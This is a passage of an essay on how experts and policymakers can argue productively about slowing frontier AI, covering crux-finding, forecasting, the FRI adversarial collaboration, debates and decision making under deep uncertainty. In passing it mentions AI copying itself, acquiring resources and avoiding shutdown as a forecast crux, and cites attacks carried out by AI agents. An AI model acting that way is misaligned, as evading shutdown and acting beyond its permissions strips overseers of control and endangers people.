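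The mistake is easy to make because a large danger does justify attempts that will probably fail. In the earlier example, a treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. If a serious attempt has a 2% chance of producing the treaty, it reduces the expected risk by 0.3 percentage points. That may be worth years of diplomacy when the catastrophe could kill billions of people. But however large the danger is, the attempt still has a 98% chance of failing, and a government that plans on success will be unprepared if it fails.

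Amodei avoids this mistake in his September essay. According to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report, he calls rivalry between the United States and China the most difficult dilemma for any limit on speed and accepts that a system to verify an agreement could take years to build. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to making the mistake when they claim that nations would accept a ban if they understood the threat. But they give reasons for this claim that critics can dispute, rather than simply asserting that nations will accept a ban because they must.

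### Whose interest does the argument serve?

Nearly everyone prominent in this dispute has something to gain. Jensen Huang, who sees no need for new laws, sells chips that a slowdown would make less valuable. Amodei wants to keep those chips from China, where some of his company's competitors operate. Industry leaders also put millions of dollars into the campaign for the November elections, according to Știrile ProTV.

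A speaker's interest in the outcome is a reason to trust their word less. Suppose a chip company's chief executive would call a licensing law unworkable 95% of the time if it were unworkable, and 90% of the time if it would work. If a listener started at 50%, hearing him call it unworkable should raise their confidence that it is unworkable only to about 51%, because he would probably have said so even if the law would work. If he said instead that the law would work, the listener's confidence that it would work should rise to 67%. Statements against a speaker's interest are more informative because self-interest is less likely to explain them.

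But this calculation applies only to what we accept on the executive's word. If he argues that criminals will ignore licences and that training costs are falling, anyone can check the costs and consider whether the conclusion follows. The argument is as strong as it would be coming from someone with no stake in the outcome. Strand had suspected that the companies' calls for a slowdown were "purely performative", but he came to think their motives hardly mattered, because rivalry between the two countries would weaken any slowdown anyway.

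A speaker's interests matter most when outsiders cannot check the claim. When a company says that its internal safeguards are adequate, the public has little to go on except the company's word. Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that they would replace some of that trust with evidence. An official's estimate of whether Congress will pass a bill is easier to check against votes and past forecasts.

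A speaker's interest is also direct evidence about feasibility when the speaker is among those who could block the proposal. If the head of a leading AI company says that companies will never accept mandatory audits, he is partly predicting his own behaviour. His financial reasons for resisting make the prediction more credible, but they also make him a worse judge of whether audits would work. The useful response is to ask what would get his company to accept audits, because few other people can answer.

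## Running the argument so that it can be settled or narrowed

Two experts can argue about an AI treaty for an hour, make good points and finish where they started, because neither said what would change their mind or checked what the other meant. Methods for preventing this range from a rule that two colleagues can follow in a meeting to a two-month project with moderators. Few researchers have tested these methods on disputes about AI, and the tests so far suggest that they are better at identifying what people disagree about than at resolving it.

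### Restating the other side's view

In the simplest method, one person states the other's claim and the main reason for it. The other corrects the statement, and the first person revises it until the other accepts the wording. They then swap roles, and neither criticises the other's view until both statements have been accepted.

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended something similar in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and added a step that suits disputes about feasibility, in which each side states the conditions under which its opponent would be right. A supporter of a joint pause might say, "If America stopped alone, and Chinese labs could keep advancing without American work to follow, China would take the lead." A critic who accepts that sentence has agreed to two conditions for China taking the lead, and the supporter can argue that neither holds.

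Restating the other person's claim reveals when two people are arguing about different proposals, like the characters in Alexander's dialogue. It fails when someone rejects every restatement to avoid committing to a position. After two or three attempts, it is reasonable to ask that person to write out the claim in their own words.

It also can't remove a disagreement that isn't caused by misunderstanding. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups with opposite views of AI risk. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates of the risk barely changed.

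### Searching for a crux

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the matter in dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, teaches a technique called double crux, in which two people each list what would change their mind and look for a claim on both lists. They then argue about that claim instead of the original one.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) sets out a procedure for language models that people can follow too. The first step is to list four to eight smaller questions that the main question depends on. The cruxes are the ones that reasonable forecasters would answer differently. Each crux then becomes a neutral factual question with two answers that contradict each other.

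For an agreement to slow AI, the list of questions might include whether satellites can find the largest data centres and whether inspectors can find small undeclared ones. Most experts would agree that satellites can find the largest sites, so that question is not a crux. A neutral wording of the second question might be "Could inspectors usually find a secret site with 1,000 AI chips within six months?"

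A little arithmetic shows whether someone has named a real crux. Before the answer is known, their present belief should equal the average of what they would believe afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(claim) = P(yes) × P(claim given yes) + P(no) × P(claim given no).

Suppose a critic is 60% sure that an agreement would be unenforceable, and says that a successful trial of inspections would lower this to 30%. If the critic thinks the trial is as likely to succeed as to fail, a failure should raise the figure to 90%. A critic who would move only to 65% after a failure has given inconsistent numbers. Either they expect the trial to fail, or its success would reassure them less than they say.

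People often have different cruxes, and when they do, settling one person's question doesn't change the other's mind. Some questions also sound decisive but are unlikely to matter. For example, a signed confession from Beijing that it planned to cheat would change many minds, but getting one is too unlikely to be worth organising a debate around.

### Mapping the argument

An argument map sets out a conclusion and the premises beneath it, and shows which premises depend on one another. Each side marks the premises it accepts, and they discuss the ones they marked differently. Take the claim that a US-China agreement to slow AI would be unenforceable. Critics might give two separate reasons for it:

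- One country could cheat in secret. This requires that it has enough undeclared chips, that inspectors would not find them in time, and that the secret project would gain something important.
- If the cheating came to light, the other country could not make it stop.

A supporter who refutes any one of the three premises about secret cheating has answered that whole reason. But the agreement could still be unenforceable because nobody could punish a violation, so the supporter has to answer that as well. Without a map of the argument, people tend to refute one reason and think they have won.

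The map also shows how quickly confidence falls as an argument adds premises. A critic who is 80% sure of each of the three premises should be only about 51% sure that all three are true, if they are independent. People who distrust long theoretical arguments for AI risk should be equally wary of long arguments that nothing can be done about that risk.

Researchers can map a disagreement without the cooperation of its participants. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps what prominent AI optimists and pessimists said about extinction, jobs and human relationships on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concludes that they differ mainly in their forecasts, causal models and ideas of intelligence and control, and less in their moral values. Manheim thought much the same about the 2023 debate about an AI pause. The method does not assess whether any premise is true, and people may have reasons they don't give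 on a podcast.

The best evidence for mapping comes from teaching. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) reported that Princeton students who practised it in a seminar improved considerably more at analysing arguments than a comparison group. This suggests that drawing maps helps people think more clearly, but it doesn't show that opponents who draw one together will agree.

### "Unenforceable" as three forecasts

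The claim that an agreement is unenforceable specifies no event or date, so it can never be shown to be wrong. The two sides can fix this by finding events that one expects and the other doesn't, and agreeing in advance who must do what, by when, and which source will settle the matter. Each side then writes down how probable it thinks each event is and what it would conclude if the event did or didn't happen.

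Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to settle even when the event is simple. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their new dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese.

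Even one official's account can leave room for dispute. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent first said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then limited this to major military operations in the same interview. Anyone who had bet on an agreement covering all military decisions would have had to argue over whether they had won.

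Three forecasts could replace the claim about enforcement:

| Question | How to settle it | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, will both governments have confirmed that their channel for AI incidents is working? | Public statements from both governments. A promise to set it up does not count. | Slightly favours the supporter | Favours the sceptic more strongly |
| In the first public trial held by 31 December 2028, will inspectors catch at least 8 of 10 forbidden training runs that another team tries to hide? | A published report on a trial with at least 1,000 chips and 10 permitted runs, at most one of which sets off a false alarm. Void if nobody holds a trial. | Favours the supporter on detection | Favours the sceptic on detection |
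| If the two countries put a limit on frontier AI into force by 31 December 2030, will it still be in force two years later, with every confirmed violation stopped within 90 days? | Findings of the agreement's inspectors, or of both governments if it has none. Withdrawal for any reason counts as no. Void if there is no agreement. | Favours the supporter | Favours the sceptic |

The incident channel is a weak but early test. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent was still describing it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish. A hotline costs little and restricts neither country, so a working one would be little evidence that either would obey a speed limit. But if they can't set up even a hotline, the sceptic has good reason to doubt that anything harder is feasible.

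The trial tests only detection. A sceptic whose real objection is that nobody could punish China should say beforehand that a successful trial would not change their mind, so that the supporter doesn't spend two years on the wrong problem.

The forecast about a working agreement comes closest to the original claim, but its answer would be yes even if one country cheated without being caught. Historians might discover the cheating decades later, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, so both sides should treat a yes as provisional.

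The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a sceptic gives the trial a 10% chance of success and a supporter gives it 60%. If the trial succeeds, the sceptic scores 0.81 and the supporter 0.16. If it fails, the sceptic scores 0.01 and the supporter 0.36. One result could be luck, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

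Forecasting has also mostly been tested over shorter periods than these disputes cover. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting by judgement comes from geopolitical questions settled within about two years. A good record on such questions is therefore a much weaker reason to listen to someone about 2032 than about 2027.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find or test what divides them. They show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and they agree beforehand what evidence should change each person's view. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

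FRI's project was an unusually thorough attempt to apply the method to AI risk. It ran through April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group was mainly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate.

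All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics had to read standard arguments for AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum.

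| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with this. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought a slowdown had become more likely. These three lowered their estimates of the risk because they had come to see a political response as more feasible.

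The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and the participants then studied four in depth. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

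One reason is that the two groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group gave the most weight to questions about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Common topics of public debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were poor cruxes for both groups.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the real-world demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023. FRI could survey the same people again to find out whether their views had changed as they predicted.

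Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups were closer on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

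Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a scientific journal as a study of the method's limits (*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, 2025). The project is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement between these two groups. It is weaker evidence that argument never changes minds, because FRI picked 22 people who already held opposing views and had thought about them at length. People new to the question may be easier to persuade.

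The project also suggests that people can agree on a policy even when their forecasts differ. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk far too high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### A joint statement by people who expect different futures

In November 2025, people with opposing forecasts tried to write down what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. The others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views, and Asterisk magazine published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

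The project grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor, Carlini and others spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Several of the statement's eleven points depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans in virtually every kind of work. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if that happened within a decade, but they disagree about whether it will. When they wrote the statement, the median dates for strong AGI on the *AI 2027* side were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

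On policy, both sides agree on the following:

- The law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers need stronger protection.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow the industry and test models.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
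- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also agree that alignment remains unsolved, so developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

A government can adopt a measure that both sides support without first deciding whose forecast is right. The statement omits the most divisive measures, including licensing, compute thresholds, treaties and pauses. It also covers only which measures would be desirable, not whether Congress would pass them, so its support for audits is compatible with the RAND panel's doubts about them.

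A joint statement can reach agreement by weakening its claims. The signers agree that AI could possibly match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, a claim that someone who thought it unlikely could also sign. Signers can also agree on something false. They expected AI before strong AGI to be unable to operate on its own for long periods, but the attack by OpenAI's agents eight months later makes that look doubtful.

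One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement gives no answer, although its authors said they were working on measurements that would distinguish their two futures. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes turning polarised debate toward developing concrete strategies. This suits feasibility disputes, because a critic who helps to draft a measure has to say which version of it might work.

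### What an audience vote can show

Speakers in a staged debate are trying to persuade the audience, so they have little reason to admit doubt or look for a shared crux. But thousands of people who would never read a technical report can hear both sides answer each other.

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems, argued against it. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

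Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it, and that 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Support was 61% in an early count and 64% in the final one. Under the rules, the side that gains votes wins, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point victory for LeCun and Mitchell.

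The vote doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because a small difference in response rates between the two sides could produce the whole result. Suppose 1,000 people voted before the debate, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents answered the email, the final vote would be 335 to 188, or 64% in favour, down from 67%.

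The three-point net change doesn't show that few people changed their minds either. Munk Debates (2023) summarised a news article as finding that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the net change would also have been three points if 20% of the audience had switched to opposing the motion and 17% had switched to supporting it.

The motion was also worded too loosely for the vote to measure one belief. LeCun argued that AI would not be an existential threat because people would not build unsafe systems. Bengio and Tegmark thought people had to recognise the threat to prevent it. A listener who expected a danger but thought engineers would overcome it could have voted either way.

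*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) avoided some of these problems by matching each person's before-and-after answers. About 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

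Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe if nobody intervened to slow the companies down. This question separates the danger from the prospects of any remedy. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits FRI's finding that people who already know the arguments are hard to persuade.

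Newcomers also became much more confident after about an hour with one main speaker. That might be because they understood the issue better or because the speaker was persuasive. The audience had chosen to attend, half of it is missing from the matched results, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The survey shows that an event can change minds, but a before-and-after vote doesn't measure whether they changed for good reasons.

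### Citizens who hear both sides

Citizens' deliberation is meant to correct for self-selected audiences. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating.

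In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss policy proposals. On the most polarised proposals, Democrats and Republicans mostly moved closer together, while the control group changed little. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University used a similar method online with about 1,500 people from four countries, who discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta sponsored the event, and nobody asked the participants whether companies should slow down.

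A deliberative poll can help assess a proposal's political feasibility by showing which drawbacks the public would accept after hearing the objections, which a quick poll measures badly. For example, most Americans want both to slow AI and to develop it faster than China, and a deliberative poll could show which they would give up if they had to choose. Ordinary citizens can't settle technical questions, such as whether a sensor would detect secret training.

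The organisers have a lot of influence, since they write the briefing and choose the experts. Governments may also ignore the result. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter" but later rejected or weakened many of them. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

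### Who has to prove what

These methods need a rule about who must support which claims, and the least controversial is that people must support what they assert. A supporter who says inspectors could detect cheating must give an argument, and so must a critic who says China would cheat. Neither can instead challenge the other to disprove the claim.

The burden of proof can also shift during a discussion. A critic has nothing to refute when someone proposes "a treaty" in one sentence. After Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty, it was reasonable to expect a critic to say which of its articles would fail.

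It is harder to agree on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under most laws, a company may release a product unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Licensing instead requires the developer to show that a model is safe. Supporters argue that the developer creates the risk, profits from it and knows most about the model. Opponents reply that nobody can prove that a new model will never cause a disaster, so a strict standard would in effect be a ban.

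People who propose restrictions often have to show that the restrictions would work, while those who favour carrying on as before do not have to defend their position. But carrying on also depends on claims about feasibility, such as the claim that companies can keep more powerful systems under control. However, governments use force to impose laws on people who may disagree with the reasons for them, which is a good argument for asking more of those who propose a law. A sensible compromise is to demand more evidence for measures that are costly or hard to reverse. For example, a reporting rule that Congress can repeal next year needs less evidence than a treaty meant to last for decades.

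### Ridicule, civility and dropping a claim

A week before the Munk Debate, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). During the debate, Mitchell dismissed her opponents' fears as ungrounded speculation. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that her manner had made LeCun look moderate but had hurt her own reputation. A commenter replied that she had seemed confident and had gained from it. The vote can't settle whether her manner helped or hurt her, because nobody knows why the audience voted as it did.

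In an experiment described in *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson and colleagues had people read a neutral article about nanotechnology, followed by either civil or insulting comments. The insulting comments left people who already supported the technology and people who did not further apart on how risky they thought it was. The study looked at online comments rather than expert debate, but it suggests that ridicule mostly pushes people further toward the side they were already on.

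Ridicule helps only listeners who already know what is wrong with a claim. Everyone else needs to hear the reason first, and the joke adds little to it. This holds even if, as a defender of ridicule could say, patiently answering absurd claims makes them look respectable. It also holds when mockery could embarrass a powerful person who refuses to reply to criticism.

Civility can help whoever benefits from delay. In 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. complained about moderates who preferred the absence of tension to justice and kept telling Black Americans to wait. AI companies keep training models while experts hold courteous meetings about whether to slow them down, so endless discussion has the same effect as deciding not to act. Rules of politeness can also make an alarming statement seem improper whether or not it is true. When Jacob Coxon said "we could all die", he was making a claim about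 risk, which should be judged by examining his reasons.

John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that abuse does more harm when it comes from the side of prevailing opinion, because it deters people from dissenting. People with an unpopular view therefore often have the most to gain from civility. They can deal with delay without being rude by setting a deadline for the discussion.

Someone who has said in advance what would count against a claim should drop the claim if that happens. Since the training pauses of August 2026, a sceptic can no longer say that companies never pause while their rivals continue. The sceptic can fairly claim instead that no company will sustain a pause, as long as that claim could also turn out to be false, for instance if a company kept its most capable models out of training for a year. But a sceptic who replaces each failed prediction with a vaguer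 one is only avoiding admitting that the predictions were wrong.

Supporters have to accept the same rule. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, could say now what they would conclude if several leaders publicly agreed that superintelligence threatened everyone but still refused to sign a ban.

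## Deciding while experts still disagree

A senator who has to vote on an AI bill next month can't wait for a verification trial in 2028. She has to judge which experts deserve more trust, then look for a choice that will still be sensible if she trusted the wrong ones.

### Whom should a non-expert believe?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The senator would face this choice if one engineer told her that inspectors could verify a limit on frontier training within five years and another told her they could not. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree with each one, the two experts' credentials and ratings from third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records.

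The senator can't check most of what the engineers say about chip security. But she may notice that one of them answers every objection while the other never rebuts any. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. It is unreliable if one engineer has simply practised debating more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack their skill. The senator can reduce this advantage by asking both engineers for written answers to the same questions, such as which device they have in mind and which adversary it has to resist.

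Counting the experts on each side is easier, but Goldman shows that an extra expert adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent of the others. Let H be the claim that verification is feasible, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. The strength of their joint evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

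If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether or not H is true, the last factor is 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. For example, suppose each expert would endorse verification 80% of the time if it were feasible and 40% of the time if it were not. A senator who starts at 50% should rise to 67% after one endorsement and to 80% after a second, independent one. If the second expert only repeats the first, the senator should stay at 67%, however many others do the same. The favourable reports on AI verification share some contributors, so they count for less than independent reports would. Levy objects that judging how independent experts are takes expertise, because good scientists routinely rely on one another's work.

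Credentials are a poor guide to whom to trust in disputes that cross several fields. A professorship in cryptography is good evidence that someone understands cryptographic proofs, but not that they know whether the Chinese government would admit inspectors. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them mostly certify those who have learned the awarders' own beliefs. If a whole field is mistaken, its members may still rate each other highly.

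Experts' interests are often easy to look up, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the senator's case, both engineers may have something at stake. One might work for a chipmaker that would have to redesign its products, and the other for an institute that raises money for verification research. A bias shared by a whole research community is harder to detect, because asking another member doesn't reveal it. The senator could instead ask someone from a neighbouring field, such as a former nuclear inspector.

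Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Nobody has tried an AI treaty, so few claims about such treaties have been tested. The senator could check related predictions, such as the engineers' forecasts of when earlier security devices would be ready, but a good record on chips is little help in predicting what the Chinese government will do.

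Levy objects more generally that people can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. A senator who trusts the wrong advisers will ask them which experts are biased, and will get bad answers. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and have much the same biases. This is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts about foreign governments than measurements of how well a sensor detects training. Still, both objections suggest that Goldman's criteria should rarely make the senator very confident about a disputed measure.

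### Working on what several proposals need

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to act without first deciding which proposal is best. They compared five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own approach to risk, a plan by three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and a framework from four US senators. They asked what would have to be true for each one to work.

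All five proposals assume that risk management standards will exist, that companies will disclose information about AI development, and that developers, users and government will share information. They differ more on techniques, such as watermarking AI output or monitoring who uses large amounts of compute. A legislator who can't tell which proposal will pass can therefore start with channels for sharing information, which would help any of them.

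Four of the five also assume that independent auditors exist and have the capacity and access to examine AI systems. That is doubtful now, because some auditors aren't independent and some audit standards are too vague about what an audit should cover. A legislator could fund training for auditors, require them to disclose their income from AI companies, and ask a standards body to define the scope of an audit.

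Whether this is worth doing depends on the chance that somebody will need the auditors. If each of the four proposals independently had a 10% chance of adoption, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The real figure should be lower, because the same hostile Congress or president could block several of them. But some demand doesn't depend on Congress. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors, and Illinois has an audit law, so even someone who shares the RAND panel's low expectations of mandatory audits has a reason to want competent auditors.

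The approach has limits. Many proposals can share an assumption because it is convenient, and meeting it does not guarantee that any of them will reduce the danger. Mina Narayanan and colleagues also warn that several policies could overburden the same few auditors. Assumptions also depend on one another, so money for training would achieve little if companies still refused to let auditors see their models.

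### Choices that are acceptable on either view

A World Bank (2022) paper describes deep uncertainty as occurring when the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely future events are, which model connects actions to outcomes, or how valuable the outcomes would be. The dispute over slowing AI fits all three parts of this definition.

Robust decision making, developed at RAND, is a method for such situations. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy against many possible futures, without first agreeing on a forecast. They identify the futures in which the policy fails and revise it. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse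 decisions. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, recommends the method for AI governance, generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the two or three most likely ones.

A much smaller example shows how people with different forecasts can choose the same policy. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | AI soon becomes dangerous | AI stays manageable |
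|---|---|---|
| Halt frontier training | 8 | −6 |
| Leave companies alone | −10 | 3 |
| Require incident reports and audits, and strengthen defences | 2 | 2 |

Suppose one legislator puts the chance of dangerous AI at 10% and another puts it at 50%. Reports, audits and defences have the best average score for both of them, and for anyone whose estimate is between about 8% and 57%. The halt scores best above that range, and leaving the companies alone scores best below it.

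But a compromise between two policies is not automatically robust. The result depends on the moderate policy doing some good if AI becomes dangerous. Suppose it scored −9 in that future, because reports and audits did almost nothing to stop a superintelligence. Then either the halt or inaction would have a better average score, whatever the probability of that future. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would probably give the policy a score like that, because they believe nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI.

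Several RAND researchers have looked for strategies that don't require a correct forecast. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and ends with several "no-regret" steps. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes concentrating on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping options open, whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience.

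Some steps come close to being "no-regret", though none fully qualifies, because each uses money and staff that could do something else. For example, a hospital that fixes weaknesses in its software is safer from ordinary criminals even if AI never becomes much more capable.

### Commitments in stages

People who disagree about whether something will happen can sometimes agree now on what to do if it does. A staged commitment combines a measure that starts immediately, a sign to watch for, and a response that the parties agree on in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response, and adjust it as conditions change. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* likewise urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

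Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) apply the idea to a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Above a compute threshold, developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. People can accept this treaty whether they think AI is fairly safe and expect the institutes never to order a pause, or are frightened and expect one soon.

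Deciding when a risk has become unacceptable is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is immature and can't certify that a system is safe. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI can help non-experts make a biological weapon. If legislators agreed beforehand on what result would justify a pause, companies would find it harder to dispute the standard later. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also differ on where oversight should start, with thresholds for regulating models ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

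The default also matters. If each new stage requires a vote, opponents can stop the process at any stage by doing nothing. A law could instead bring the next stage into force automatically when the warning sign appears, unless Congress votes to prevent it. Such a law would be harder to pass, and a false alarm could trigger a costly restriction.

Each stage also takes time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could build an equally capable model with about a fifth of the compute by the end of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. Regulators therefore need to choose a warning sign that appears early enough to leave time for the response.

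### Paying to reduce the uncertainty

Research can make a measure more feasible, and it can also show that the measure won't work. Take verification research that costs c. Let p be the chance that the research makes possible an agreement that would not otherwise have happened, and let V be the value of that agreement. The research is worth its cost if

pV > c.

If the cost c is 1 and the value V is 50, the break-even chance is 2%. An optimist who puts p at 40% expects a benefit of 20, and a sceptic who puts it at 5% expects 2.5. Both benefits exceed the cost, so both people should fund the research even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Someone who puts p at 1% expects a benefit of 0.5, which is less than the cost, and should not fund it.

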